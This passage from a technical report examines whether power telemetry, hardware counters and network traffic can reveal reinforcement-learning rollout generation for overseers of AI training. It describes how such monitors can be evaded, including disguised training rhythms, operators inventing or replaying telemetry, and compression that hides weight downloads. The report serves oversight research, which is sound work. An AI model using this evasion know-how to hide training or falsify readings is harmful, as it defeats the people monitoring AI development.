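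Log-strength is how far the frequency stands above the typical level for that piece, on a logarithmic scale. The detector keeps the best path and raises an alarm if that path's score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1 per cent of simulated sites without the large training run triggered an alarm. The detector found every training run when the drift was moderate and 96 per cent when it was extreme. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When the meter averaged over a full second, the detector found only about a third of the runs, because averaging over the length of a typical training step smooths out the rhythm.

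In all three studies, attempts to disguise training lowered the detection rate, sometimes sharply, but they usually made the training slower or less efficient.

### Why a rollout worker should look like inference

A dedicated rollout worker shows none of these signs because it runs only forward passes, has no optimiser and exchanges no gradients with other machines. These detectors should therefore label it as inference, although none of the studies draws that conclusion or tests it. Their accuracy of 96 to 98 per cent does not show how well a rollout worker can be distinguished from a serving machine, because the detectors were built to treat all inference as one class.

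The workload lists confirm that these studies did not compare rollout generation with ordinary serving. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs include image classifiers, language models, and fine-tuning on one or more GPUs. Their inference runs include 264 with language models, but none is listed as rollout generation, and they name serving many users at once as a gap in their data. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference class is narrower, consisting of forward passes over 512-token inputs in the same batch sizes as the training runs. It includes no decoding, so it represents neither a rollout worker nor a normal serving machine. Kimpson and colleagues did simulate decoding with requests that continually join and leave the batch, but they had not checked their model of inference against measured power.

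A meter records only the amount of power at each moment. Kimpson and colleagues therefore argue that if two jobs produce power traces with the same statistical properties, any detector working from those traces will flag them equally often, however good its algorithm or fast its sampling. A better sensor can separate rollouts from serving only if the two produce statistically different traces.

A random forest might not classify every rollout worker as inference, because it learns whatever patterns happened to separate its examples, and some rollout workers could match the examples of training by accident. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power measurements, power dropped almost to idle at regular intervals during fine-tuning because the program paused to save a copy of the weights. During continuous serving, power swung repeatedly between prefill and decode but never returned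 to idle. A worker in a synchronous system would show both patterns, with swings while it generates and a deep drop while it waits for the learner. A classifier that associated regular deep drops with training might therefore flag it. The worker would indeed be part of a training run, but its computation would still be inference, and the same classifier would presumably also flag an ordinary batch inference job that paused between batches.

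The type of task could also matter. Agentic rollouts involve more prefill than mathematics rollouts, and prefill was the part of inference closest to training in the arithmetic-intensity tests. A detector that misclassified agentic rollouts as training would probably misclassify commercial coding assistants too.

Kimpson and colleagues found a similar weakness in power meters. They simulated inference in which the load rose and fell sharply 0.9 times a second, and three classifiers labelled every trace as training, with thresholds set for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on normal inference. They warn that offline batch inference, such as evaluating a model on many tasks, could produce a training-like cycle in practice. Synchronous rollout generation also runs in batches, but its main cycle is much slower. The shortest rollout phases in the TAILROLL tests lasted 30 seconds, so the cycle would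 repeat at most about 0.03 times a second, roughly a tenth of the lowest frequency that the site-power detector searches.

An overseer could look for slower cycles in longer recordings. Showing that a five-minute cycle repeats would require a recording much longer than five minutes, and customer demand also rises and falls over that time. A regular cycle with the same deep pause each time would be suspicious, but it would be equally consistent with rollouts and scheduled batch inference. An asynchronous rollout system might have no such cycle.

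### Average power can point the wrong way

If training needs three times the arithmetic per token, one might expect the learner to draw the most power and rollout workers to draw less. Measurements from the training of Olmo 3, an open language model, show the reverse. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) gives the average power per GPU in the stages after pre-training:

| Stage | Average power per GPU |
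|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 560–660 watts |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 272–361 watts |
| Reinforcement learning: rollout generation | about 600 watts |
| Reinforcement learning: learner | 130–220 watts |

The GPUs generating rollouts drew about as much power as GPUs doing supervised fine-tuning. The learner drew only a fraction of that because it spent much of its time waiting for trajectories. A rule that treated high power as a sign of training would therefore have flagged the rollout workers and missed the learner.

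The table has no serving machine for comparison, so the measurements don't show that high power identifies rollouts. A busy serving machine running the same model could draw just as much power, and idle time would lower the average for either. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's cloud in which inference used less power than training. The study compared training with inference in general, and some of the gap could come from how heavily customers used the machines.

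Power levels also depend on how the operator configures the hardware. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes a controller developed at NVIDIA that lowers GPU clock speeds during reinforcement learning to save electricity. It sets separate speeds for generation and training and adjusts them as answers get longer or shorter. In online use, it cut GPU energy per training token by up to 16.9 per cent with a modest loss of speed. If such controllers become common, a detector trained on the power levels of GPUs at default settings would measure different levels, even when the operator only wanted to reduce electricity costs.

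### Differences that a sensor might still pick up

The size of the batch could leave a trace. At every decode step, the engine reads each weight from memory once and uses it for all the requests in the batch. A weight stored as a 16-bit number occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations per request. If the batch contains R requests, and one ignores the KV cache,

arithmetic intensity ≈ 2R operations / 2 bytes = R operations per byte

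A GPU working on 200 requests at once does about 200 operations for each byte of weights it reads, while one working on 20 does about 20. Since no user is waiting for a rollout, the operator can choose the larger batch, which uses more of the chip's arithmetic capacity and probably more power.

The difference is hard to use, however. NVML's utilisation counter measures the share of time in which the GPU was running any program, so it can be close to 100 per cent at either batch size. Power draw is more informative, but it also depends on the model, the chip and the length of the text, because longer text requires more reading from the KV cache. The batch also shrinks towards the end of a synchronous rollout phase as the shorter answers finish. A popular commercial service may run large batches all day, and so may batch inference, which has no waiting users to limit the batch size.

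Pauses for new weights are more closely tied to training. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways of loading new weights in asynchronous systems. A worker can finish all its answers in progress first, which is a drained update, or interrupt them, as AReaL does, which is an in-flight update. In the telemetry, a drained update should appear as a gradual decline in load, a pause, and then a wave of prefill for new tasks, while an in-flight update should appear as an abrupt stop followed by a burst of prefill. The PCIe counters might also register the incoming weights if they enter the GPU over PCIe.

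Nobody has published a test of how reliably telemetry can recognise either sequence. Counters that report once a second could miss a short pause or average it away, although a current probe would probably catch it. Loading weights also resembles an optimiser update, because in both cases the chip moves a lot of data and does very little arithmetic. The dip-finding rule from Gargiulo and Kulp might therefore respond to weight loading, or the low-frequency condition might exclude it. In any case, one pause is weak evidence, and only frequent pauses would point to training.

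The time that rollout workers spend waiting for the learner may be easier to measure. Sharma and colleagues tested lower clock speeds on H100 GPUs and found that synchronous systems with separate generation and training pools saved 24 to 28 per cent of their energy per training token with almost no loss of speed. Systems that used the same GPUs for both jobs saved only 5 to 12 per cent across the two kinds of GPU tested. The researchers attribute the larger saving to the time each pool spends waiting for the other. NVIDIA's default power management keeps clock speeds near their peak during those waits, so clock speed would be a poor indicator of waiting, but a drop in power and processor activity should be visible. In asynchronous systems, too, a pool that finishes early may have to wait for the other. But serving GPUs can also sit idle when customer demand is low, so idle time alone would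 not identify a rollout worker.

Colocated systems offer much stronger evidence because the GPUs that generate the rollouts also run the backward pass and optimiser update. A detector like those in the three studies should label the work alternately as inference and training. A machine that only serves a finished model has no training phase, so regular alternation would be a good reason to suspect reinforcement learning.

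The chance of catching it depends on how often the observer looks. Suppose generation takes up 80 per cent of each step. A short recording at a random moment then has about a one-in-five chance of falling in the training phase. With ten recordings at independent random times, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 per cent. If generation takes up 95 per cent of the step, as in some runs with very long answers, ten recordings would catch the training phase only about 40 per cent of the time. Continuous monitoring avoids this problem because it covers complete steps. But in a colocated system the observer is detecting the training phase, and the rollouts become recognisable only because they share a GPU with it. Once an operator moves generation to separate machines, that evidence stays with the learner.

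### Can sensors distinguish one kind of inference from another?

The three training detectors put rollouts and serving in a single category, inference. There is some evidence that hardware readings can distinguish between kinds of inference. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check which kind of model a GPU is running without access to the model. It uses detailed performance counters for each kernel, one of the many small programs that make up a model's computation on a GPU.

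According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave uses 24 of these counters to separate families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. They also report that collecting the counters adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. The delay comes from Nsight Compute, a tool programmers use to find faults and bottlenecks in individual kernels. An overseer might use it for an occasional spot check on a machine that can be taken out of normal service, but no provider could run it continuously on customers' jobs.

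The accuracy figure calls for some caution as evidence on this question. The paper's code, published on GitHub as sept-usc's *Wave*, contains tests on three types of GPU that check whether a model is at least as large, or at most as large, as its operator claims, using claims that are 25 per cent too low or too high. The method works because the number of operations and the amount of data in each matrix multiplication depend on the model's width and number of layers. Checking a model's size is a narrower task than sorting inference jobs by purpose, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other.

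Even the basic counters can reveal information about the model. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Energon, that used only a GPU's power and temperature readings from NVML. Energon identified the family and some design settings of another user's transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The attack could run without administrator rights.

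Wave and Energon both extract facts about the model's structure. A rollout worker and a serving machine that run the same model multiply matrices of the same sizes. Gao and colleagues note that an organisation's reinforcement learning and serving teams often work together on one inference engine, so the two machines often run the same kernels as well. Identifying the model more precisely would therefore not show whether it is generating rollouts or serving ordinary requests. It could still help by showing that the model on a suspected rollout worker has the same size and design as one the company is known to be training. Many companies serve one version of a model while they train the next, so a match would not be conclusive.

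A detector for rollouts would have to rely on when the work arrives and how much of it the chip handles at once. Both depend on the load and the operator's choices, so they vary far more between companies than the arithmetic of a backward pass does. A classifier might separate one company's rollouts from its customer traffic very well and then fail at another company. The cross-GPU results from Rahman and Tajdari do not address this risk, because they show only that a training detector carries over to new hardware.

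### Whether an overseer can trust the readings

The value of telemetry also depends on who controls it. A cloud provider monitoring a customer is in a fairly good position, because it runs the host system and can read the counters itself. An outside inspector has a harder problem when monitoring the provider, or a company that owns its data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator normally controls the software that reads the counters, and could therefore invent the values or replay a recording from a permitted job.

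Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on protections against tampering. The operator must not be able to alter readings as they pass from the chip's sensors to the monitoring program. The hardware must sign the readings with a built-in key so that the inspector can detect substituted or replayed data. The machine must also check at start-up that it is running the approved monitoring software, because a modified version could label every job as inference. Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier and left these protections for others to build.

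An independent meter offers a partial check. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power that NVML reported for the GPU with readings from a smart plug at the wall. For an idle baseline and 12 ordinary workloads, the relationship was

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts

so an increase in the reported figure corresponded to nearly the same increase at the wall. The typical error was 38 watts, which is small enough to expose crudely invented readings from a GPU that draws several hundred watts. A shared data centre would be harder to check in this way, because one meter may cover many machines.

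The current probe doesn't rely on the operator's software, but someone has to open the server to install it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. A meter on the site's power supply is less intrusive, but it is the sensor least suited to finding an individual rollout worker because it measures only the site's total power.

Security advice can conflict with oversight. After the Energon attack, NVIDIA recommended turning telemetry off for confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data even from the machine's owner, and for GPUs divided among several users. A rule that relied on telemetry would need an exception to this advice, with access limited to the overseer. Otherwise, the readings would be missing for the customers most careful about confidentiality.

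Even with reliable readings, the scientific gaps would remain. Rahman and Tajdari tested single servers with at most eight GPUs, all NVIDIA models from 2020 or later. Gargiulo and Kulp used one card and models of up to 21 billion parameters. Kimpson and colleagues measured the overhead of disguising a training run on an A100, but their detection rates come from simulated power data. Power readings from the A100 could not replace the simulation, because the rhythm changed the card's draw by only a few watts out of about 370. The largest models run on many chips at once in both serving and rollout generation, and none of these experiments measured that setting.

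A direct test would take fairly little compute. Rahman and Tajdari collected their whole dataset in about 117 GPU-hours. A researcher could use the same model, inference engine and GPUs for replayed customer traffic at several levels of demand, ordinary batch inference, and synchronous and asynchronous rollouts. The test should cover both mathematics and agentic tasks, and should evaluate the detector on an operator whose systems were not in its training examples. Batch inference is the workload most likely to cause false alarms because, like rollout generation, it uses large batches and has no users waiting, and it differs only in that its weights are not repeatedly updated.

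## What do repeated weight downloads reveal?

A batch inference job can use the same weights from start to finish, but a rollout worker needs updated weights throughout the training run, because otherwise its trajectories would come from an outdated version of the model. If the learner is in another building, each update travels over a network link that a cloud provider or network observer may be able to monitor. Encryption does not hide an update's size, timing or source address.

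### How long a worker can wait

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, describe a system with a central learner and rollout workers in many places, in which the user chooses the largest policy lag to allow. The learner stays busy as long as

κT ≥ D + κR / μ

where κ is the number of training steps between two deliveries of weights, T the time one step takes, D the time a delivery takes, R the number of trajectories each step uses, and μ the number of trajectories that all the workers together produce per unit of time. In words, the time between deliveries has to cover one delivery and the generation of κ batches.

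The INTELLECT-2 timings show why an operator might want fewer deliveries. A training step took about 22 minutes and a delivery about 14. With a delivery at every step, the rule leaves 8 minutes to generate a batch. Delivering at every second step leaves 30 minutes for two batches, or 15 minutes each, so the workers could be about half as fast. The rule understates the available time if workers keep generating with the old weights during a delivery, as they did in INTELLECT-2. Fewer deliveries reduce the hardware and bandwidth needed, but policy lag limits how far apart they can be.

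By default, ECHO-2 sets κ to one less than the permitted lag. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with permitted lags of 3, 4, 6 and 11 steps. Reward and accuracy stayed within about 5 per cent of synchronous training at lags up to 6, but training diverged at 11. A step took about 27 minutes in the runs with lags of 3 and 4. At that pace, the default κ would deliver new weights roughly every two and a quarter hours for a lag of 6, and every four and a half hours for a lag of 11. The longest workable interval for this model was between those two.

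Other training methods have different limits. *Efficient LoRA Synchronization for Distributed On-Policy Post-Training* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) reports that updating the workers only every few steps can noticeably harm the student in distillation, where a stronger model grades the student's own attempts token by token. By contrast, the method mentioned earlier stayed stable with trajectories 128 updates old. If each update took 27 minutes, its workers could go more than two days without new weights. Longer intervals may also slow learning. Song and colleagues cite an analysis in which the highest stable learning rate falls roughly in proportion to the lag.

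An observer therefore can't assume one standard interval between downloads. Systems with published measurements have intervals of minutes to a few hours, but intervals of days are possible in principle.

### From learner to worker through INTELLECT-2's relays

The INTELLECT-2 learner sent weights to the volunteers' machines through relay servers. It cut each new checkpoint, the complete file of weights, into pieces and streamed them to the relays, which distributed them much as a content delivery network distributes video. The machines could start downloading before the relays had the whole file.

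A worker first requested a dummy file from every relay to measure the connection. It then picked relays at random, with better odds for those with a higher expected throughput:

expected throughput = success rate × bandwidth

Jaghouar and colleagues spread downloads across several relays, because workers would otherwise have crowded onto the fastest one and because several connections together carry more data than any one alone. A worker could therefore receive parts of one file from several addresses, and an observer counting data by source address would have to add up the counts to see the file's full size.

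The worker assembled the pieces into a file and calculated a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. If the checksum did not match the learner's, the worker discarded the file and moved on to the next version, because a second download would probably have finished too late to be useful. The relays saved disk space by keeping only the last five versions, since the system usually rejected trajectories from older ones.

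The 62-gigabyte file took an average of 14 minutes to deliver, or about 590 megabits per second. If a worker had a typical connection and downloaded every version, it spent nearly two thirds of its time receiving weights. Its internet provider would have recorded a long burst of traffic, a short break, and then another burst of the same size. The bursts began at the same time across workers, but those with better connections to the relays finished earlier.

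The provider hosting a worker could see the relays' addresses but not the learner's. Whoever ran the relays could see much more of the run. The relays' firewall accepted connections only from machines currently taking part, so the operator had an up-to-date list of the workers' addresses.

### ECHO-2 passes weights from worker to worker

Jaghouar and colleagues decided against letting workers pass weights to each other because it would have shown the volunteers each other's addresses and exposed their machines to attack. ECHO-2 does use this method, because the learner's connection can be too slow to supply every worker.

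Suppose the learner can send 800 megabits per second, the highest limit that Song and colleagues tested, and 76 workers download from it directly. Each gets about 10.5 megabits per second, and a 64-gigabyte file takes 13 or 14 hours. ECHO-2 instead arranges the workers in chains:

number of chains ≈ learner's sending capacity / capacity of one worker's connection

If each worker can handle 100 megabits per second, there are eight chains. The learner sends the file to only eight workers, the first in each chain, and every worker forwards each piece to the next one as soon as it arrives. All 76 workers can then receive data at close to 100 megabits per second, and the transfer takes about an hour and a half.

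In a test with nine workers, forwarding cut the time for a new version to reach about 90 per cent of the workers from 1,830 to 1,437 seconds. Without forwarding, the learner also sat idle for 132 seconds between steps. The researchers later trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with 76 consumer graphics cards on a wide-area network. The model's rewards closely followed those from a comparison run in which the rollout machines had a fast local connection to the learner.

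With forwarding, most workers receive the weights from another worker. ECHO-2 ranks workers by speed and reliability and reorders the chains as those measurements change, so the sending address may differ from one delivery to the next. An observer looking for many machines that download from one server would find only the first worker in each chain.

But forwarding also leaves a sign, because every worker except the last in a chain sends out about as much data as it receives, at almost the same time. Large clusters sometimes distribute software among their own machines this way, but a rented machine that forwards many gigabytes to machines at unrelated companies every hour or two would be much harder to explain as commercial serving.

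### A worked example with full copies

In a simple example, one worker, or a group of GPUs acting as one, generates rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter policy. The example assumes that each parameter takes two bytes and that the worker downloads a full copy of the weights every 20 minutes around the clock, which is close to the pace of INTELLECT-2.

32 billion × 2 bytes = 64 GB per delivery

64 GB × 72 deliveries = 4.6 TB per day

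64 GB × 8 bits per byte / 1,200 seconds ≈ 430 Mbit/s on average

A serving machine may load the same 64 gigabytes once and keep them for weeks. Over four weeks, that averages about 0.2 megabits per second, roughly 2,000 times less than a machine that repeatedly downloads new weights to generate rollouts. With a difference this large, a cloud provider's ordinary records of incoming data would be enough to raise the suspicion of rollout generation, without a dedicated detector.

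The result depends on the interval between downloads and on where the observer measures. A worker that gets a full copy every two and a quarter hours, the longest interval that worked in the ECHO-2 tests, averages about 63 megabits per second. In ROSE, the system that runs rollouts on customer-serving GPUs, each GPU fetches only the part of the model it will hold. If four GPUs share one copy, each receives about a quarter of it, but the building's incoming connection still carries the full copy.

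In many runs, the weights never travel over an outside line. Gao and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the training and rollout clusters share a site and exchange weights over its fast internal links. The site's operator could measure that traffic, but an internet carrier could not. Repeated downloads are therefore mainly a sign of rollout generation scattered across places far from the other evidence of training.

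### Most weights stay the same between versions

The example overstates the traffic of a well-engineered system, because successive versions of a policy are nearly identical. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, compared the weights before and after each optimiser update in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. About 99 per cent of the values were exactly the same after one update, and more than 98 per cent were the same after eight.

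They trace this to rounding. During training, the learner keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight, but the model runs on a 16-bit version called BF16, which can store only certain values. To move a weight w to the next storable value, an update generally has to be at least about

|w| / 256

A weight of 0.01 must change by roughly 0.00004 before its stored 16-bit value changes. The researchers used Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, at a learning rate of 0.000003, and a typical Adam update is about as large as the learning rate. It would therefore take around 13 such updates in the same direction to change the stored value. The precise copy accumulates these small changes, but rollout workers don't need them until the 16-bit value changes. Between 95 and 98 per cent of the weights in the five models were so large that a typical update would not change their 16-bit value.

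Gao and colleagues found the same pattern independently. When they compared weights at the tenth training step of an 8-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model, over 95 per cent of the values had not changed. They explain this differently, saying that reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to keep the policy from moving far in one step. The two explanations are compatible, since the algorithms make small updates and rounding then hides most of them. Rounding seems essential to the pattern, though. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of parameters received a non-zero gradient at every step, and they cite earlier work in which the sparsity vanished when the whole model ran in 32-bit numbers.

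A learner can therefore send a weight delta, which contains only the changed values and their positions. Miahi and Belilovsky tested this on grail, a training system with anonymous rollout workers around the world. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average update was 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy. Workers received new weights about every six minutes. On a 400-megabit connection, a full copy would have taken 280 seconds of that time, while the delta took about two seconds. The reconstructed weights matched the learner's exactly in every transfer.

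ROSE also sends deltas between clusters. Over 20-gigabit-per-second links, this kept transfers within 20 seconds, whereas a full copy of a large model could take minutes.

Applied to the example, a delta with 2 per cent of the values gives

0.02 × 32 billion × (2 bytes for the value + 4 for its position) ≈ 3.8 GB

or 26 megabits per second with a delivery every 20 minutes. The 2 per cent is a reasonable assumption for a run like INTELLECT-2, which made eight optimiser updates per step. INTELLECT-2 also used a learning rate one tenth as high as in the main sparsity tests, so even fewer values would probably have changed. The only measurement on a model of this size is the one by Gao and colleagues, who report over 95 per cent unchanged. At 5 per cent changed, the delta would be 9.6 gigabytes, or 64 megabits per second.

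Storing each position as its distance from the previous one reduces the size further, and general-purpose compression can then shrink the whole file. If the 130-fold reduction on grail held for the larger model, each delivery would be about half a gigabyte and the average rate a little over 3 megabits per second. Miahi and Belilovsky also estimate that the unchanged share would rise to around 99.7 per cent if workers ran the model in 8-bit numbers, because larger changes would be lost in rounding. They have not tested this, and their results may not carry over to optimisers other than Adam.

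Even when updates are sent as deltas, a new worker needs a complete copy of the weights first, because a delta can only be applied to the version it modifies. The grail learner publishes a complete copy every 50 versions. A worker that has missed an update downloads the latest complete copy and applies all the deltas since. Large transfers therefore still occur when a worker joins or recovers from a fault, but a serving machine also downloads a full model when it starts.

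### Some runs send only an adapter

Developers can shrink deliveries further by training fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix with a rows and b columns, the adapter is two thin matrices that together contain r(a + b) numbers, where r is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, the adapter has about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 32 times fewer. A higher rank can represent more complicated changes to the model but makes the file larger.

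Li and colleagues report that a rank-64 adapter for a 1.7-billion-parameter model is 139.5 megabytes. If the worker in the example received a 0.3-gigabyte adapter every 20 minutes, its downloads would average 2 megabits per second. The 0.3-gigabyte size is an assumption and implies a fairly low rank for a 32-billion-parameter model, but even a 1-gigabyte adapter would average less than 7 megabits per second.

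Most of an adapter's values change at every update, so sending only the changed ones saves little. Li and colleagues instead send the workers a compressed version of the gradients. Each worker runs the same optimiser update as the learner and gets the same new adapter. With the strongest compression they tested on a logic-puzzle task, the messages were 1.6 per cent of the adapter's size, or about 2.2 megabytes. The trained model solved 81.6 per cent of the puzzles in at least one of four attempts, compared with 83.2 per cent when the learner sent the full adapter. That difference is within the variation between runs, although average accuracy per attempt fell more, from 48.6 to 45.7 per cent.

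This method moves part of the evidence from the network to the chip. The worker still computes no gradients, but it applies an optimiser update and must store the optimiser's running statistics. With Adam, these take eight bytes per adapter value, or about 560 megabytes for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Someone who could inspect the machine's memory might recognise them. The update probably would not show up on a power meter, because it involves only about 70 million values.

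| What the example worker receives | Size of one delivery | Total per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy every 20 minutes | 64 GB | 4.6 TB | 430 Mbit/s |
| Delta with 5% of values every 20 minutes | 9.6 GB | 690 GB | 64 Mbit/s |
| Delta with 2% of values every 20 minutes | 3.8 GB | 280 GB | 26 Mbit/s |
| 0.3 GB adapter every 20 minutes | 0.3 GB | 22 GB | 2 Mbit/s |
| For comparison: serving machine, full copy every four weeks | 64 GB | 2.3 GB | 0.2 Mbit/s |

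The researchers built these methods to save bandwidth, and their papers are about cost and speed. As a side effect, the methods make the traffic less visible, so the sign will probably weaken in ordinary use even if nobody tries to hide it. The saving is also largest where the sign would otherwise be strongest, because operators with slow links between distant sites benefit most from smaller deliveries.

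### Serving moves weights too

Comparing against a machine that loads its model once a month makes detection look easier than it often is. Many commercial services start extra replicas (further running copies of the model) when demand rises and stop them when it falls. Gao and colleagues found that returning a GPU from rollouts to serving takes tens of seconds, partly because the model has to be reloaded. An operator who can tolerate that delay might do this several times a day. A machine that loads a 64-gigabyte model three times a day receives 192 gigabytes if the file comes over the network. That is about two-thirds of the 280 gigabytes of deltas in the example and almost nine times the traffic of the adapter run.

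Daily download volume therefore distinguishes serving from rollouts that use full copies, but not reliably from those that use deltas or adapters. Timing may help, because a new serving replica loads its weights once, before it starts work, while a rollout worker receives new weights during its work. Replicas also start in response to customer demand, so their downloads tend to follow the daily traffic cycle.

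When a company releases a new model, all its serving machines need new weights at about the same time. For a few minutes or hours, this traffic may be hard to distinguish from a learner's broadcast to its workers. A single release would not be suspicious, but Cursor's update cycles, about two hours for Tab and five for Composer, are close to the delivery intervals in the ECHO-2 tests. A detector that looked for such intervals could flag machines that serve customers.

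Ordinary serving can resemble training for longer when it uses adapters. A company that hosts customised models can keep one base model on its machines and load a customer's adapter when that customer sends a request. A machine may then download files of a few hundred megabytes all day, much like the adapter worker in the example. Customer requests determine when it downloads them, and it fetches the same adapters repeatedly unless it keeps them in memory. In a training run, each new adapter replaces the previous one. An observer who sees only encrypted traffic can check the timing of the downloads but not whether an adapter has appeared before.

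Operators publish little about how often their machines reload models or swap adapters. Without such figures, nobody can set a sensible threshold for the volume of incoming data, because we don't know how many ordinary inference servers would exceed it.

### Timing, sources and versions

Compression hides the volume of weight downloads more than their regular timing. The workers on grail received new weights about every six minutes whether a delivery was large or small, and encryption does not hide the interval. If a machine received a few gigabytes every 20 minutes, day and night, for a week, customer demand would be a difficult explanation to support. Regular timing is weaker evidence when deliveries are small, because backups, monitoring programs and databases also exchange data on fixed schedules. The interval may also drift, because training steps take longer when answers get longer.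 In ROSE, serving GPUs fetch weights from a relay when they need them, which could make the timing even less regular.

A cloud provider can strengthen the timing evidence with readings from the chip. If each delivery coincides with the pause and burst of prefill that a weight update causes, the incoming files are probably weights rather than backups. Neither observation is conclusive alone, but few ordinary services would produce both together dozens of times a day.

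Only someone who can see enough of the machines can tell that one source is feeding many of them. A provider hosting a single INTELLECT-2 worker would see some relay addresses but could not tell how many other workers used them. On grail, the weights pass through general-purpose cloud storage that many unrelated companies also use, so an observer can learn almost nothing from the address alone. The storage company can learn more, because it can see many machines repeatedly reading new files from one customer's account. Software updates and model releases also go from one source to many machines, but they rarely recur every few minutes for weeks.

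The strongest evidence of rollout generation would be that the downloaded files are successive versions of one model. Two consecutive full copies from a reinforcement learning run should agree in 98 or 99 per cent of their values. A restarted replica, by contrast, loads the same file as before, and two customers' adapters have no particular relation to each other. The similarity between versions makes deliveries small, and it would also make them easy to recognise for anyone who could read the files. Hardly any outside observer can, although a developer could keep a log of versions for an inspector. File size is a poor substitute because full copies of one model are all about the same size, whether or not the weights have changed.

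Even if repeated weight downloads are proven to be successive versions of a model, they show only that the model is still changing, not whether the machine receiving them is helping to train it. Developers commonly test a model at intervals during training, and a machine that runs those tests also needs each new version. It runs batch inference and returns only scores, so its output does not become training data. To distinguish it from a machine that generates rollouts, an observer also has to examine what the machine sends back.

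## What can a network observer learn from trajectory uploads and other traffic?

A machine that only evaluates a model can return a few scores, but a rollout worker has to return the text of its trajectories because the learner trains on it. These uploads are so small that an observer would probably overlook them. They are more informative when the observer compares them with the incoming weights.

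### What a worker sends back

A trajectory consists mainly of token identifiers, the numbers that stand for word fragments in the model's vocabulary. Each fits in four bytes. Many systems add the probability that the policy gave each token, which typically takes another four bytes per token. The upload may also include a reward if the worker scores its own attempts. In an open network, where strangers contribute machines, the upload must also include some evidence that the worker ran the right model.

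The INTELLECT-2 volunteers' machines saved their trajectories as Parquet files, a common format for tables of data, and uploaded them to a remote folder. Each file contained rewards as well as text. The machines also ran the programs that the model wrote. Jaghouar and colleagues calculated token probabilities on the training cluster instead of using the workers' values, because they found that the values from vLLM were numerically unstable.

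Each trajectory came with a proof made with TOPLOC, a method for checking inference on untrusted machines. While the model generates text, the worker records a short code computed from the network's final internal activations at every 32nd token. A validator later runs the finished text through the same model and checks that the activations match. Checking is up to 100 times as fast as generation because the validator processes the whole text in parallel. Producing the proofs slowed generation by about 1 per cent.

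The grail platform, which Miahi and Belilovsky used to test weight deltas, has a similar check. For each token, the worker selects 32 activations, rounds them coarsely and condenses them into a four-byte code. Together, an identifier and this code take up eight bytes, the same as an identifier and a probability.

Very little task data has to travel in the other direction. Each INTELLECT-2 worker picked its own tasks from the dataset using a random-number seed:

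seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

Validators could repeat the calculation to catch workers that chose easy problems. The rest of the traffic was mostly short, regular messages. Workers queried a server to find which training step still needed trajectories and sent "heartbeats" to show that they were running.

### Why the upload is small

Suppose the example worker from the previous section generates 2,000 tokens a second. This speed is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the hardware and the length of the answers. Between two weight deliveries, 20 minutes apart, the worker produces

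2,000 tokens per second × 1,200 seconds = 2.4 million tokens

2.4 million tokens × 8 bytes ≈ 19 MB

The worker downloads 64 gigabytes in the same period. Its upload averages 0.13 megabits per second, far less than a video call. Generating one token takes about 64 billion operations but produces only eight bytes. A full copy of the weights contains all 32 billion parameters, however much text the worker generates with them.

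The INTELLECT-2 run had a similar imbalance. Each step used 4,096 trajectories, and target lengths in the main run ranged from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. If the average was 6,000 tokens, at eight bytes each, the batch from all the workers came to about 200 megabytes, while each worker downloaded 62 gigabytes to contribute its share.

Sending the same amount of text to customers usually takes much more data. Chat services stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it, and every piece needs its own packaging. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), which proposes recording all traffic at a data centre's boundary, estimates this packaging at about 200 bytes per token. At that rate, 2.4 million tokens would take 480 megabytes, 25 times the size of the trajectory file.

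Cankaya and colleagues chose this figure as a worst case, with one token in each message, but some services put many tokens in a message. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) estimated about 55 tokens per message for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and about 4.5 characters of text per token across models. With those figures, the packaging shrinks to about 9 megabytes and the text adds 11, for a total of about 20 megabytes, almost the same as the rollout worker's upload. An observer therefore can't distinguish rollout generation from serving by the volume of outgoing data unless they already know how the service packages its answers.

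### The ratio of downloads to uploads

Upload volume also depends on how busy a machine is. A small service and a large rollout job might send the same amount. The ratio of downloads to uploads is more useful because it compares the text leaving a machine with the weights needed to generate it. For a rollout worker,

ratio = size of one weight delivery / (tokens per second × seconds between deliveries × bytes per token)

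The table applies this to the example worker and adds two machines that load the same model once and keep it for four weeks. The download figures for those two machines are averages over the four weeks and exclude the inputs they receive.

| Type of work | Received in 20 minutes | Sent in 20 minutes | Received to sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, full copies of the weights | 64 GB | 19 MB | About 3,300 to 1 |
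| Rollouts, deltas with 2% of values | 3.8 GB | 19 MB | About 200 to 1 |
| Rollouts, 0.3 GB adapter | 0.3 GB | 19 MB | About 16 to 1 |
| Batch inference, output saved in the same format | 32 MB | 19 MB | About 1.7 to 1 |
| Serving, one token per message | 32 MB | 480 MB | About 1 to 15 |

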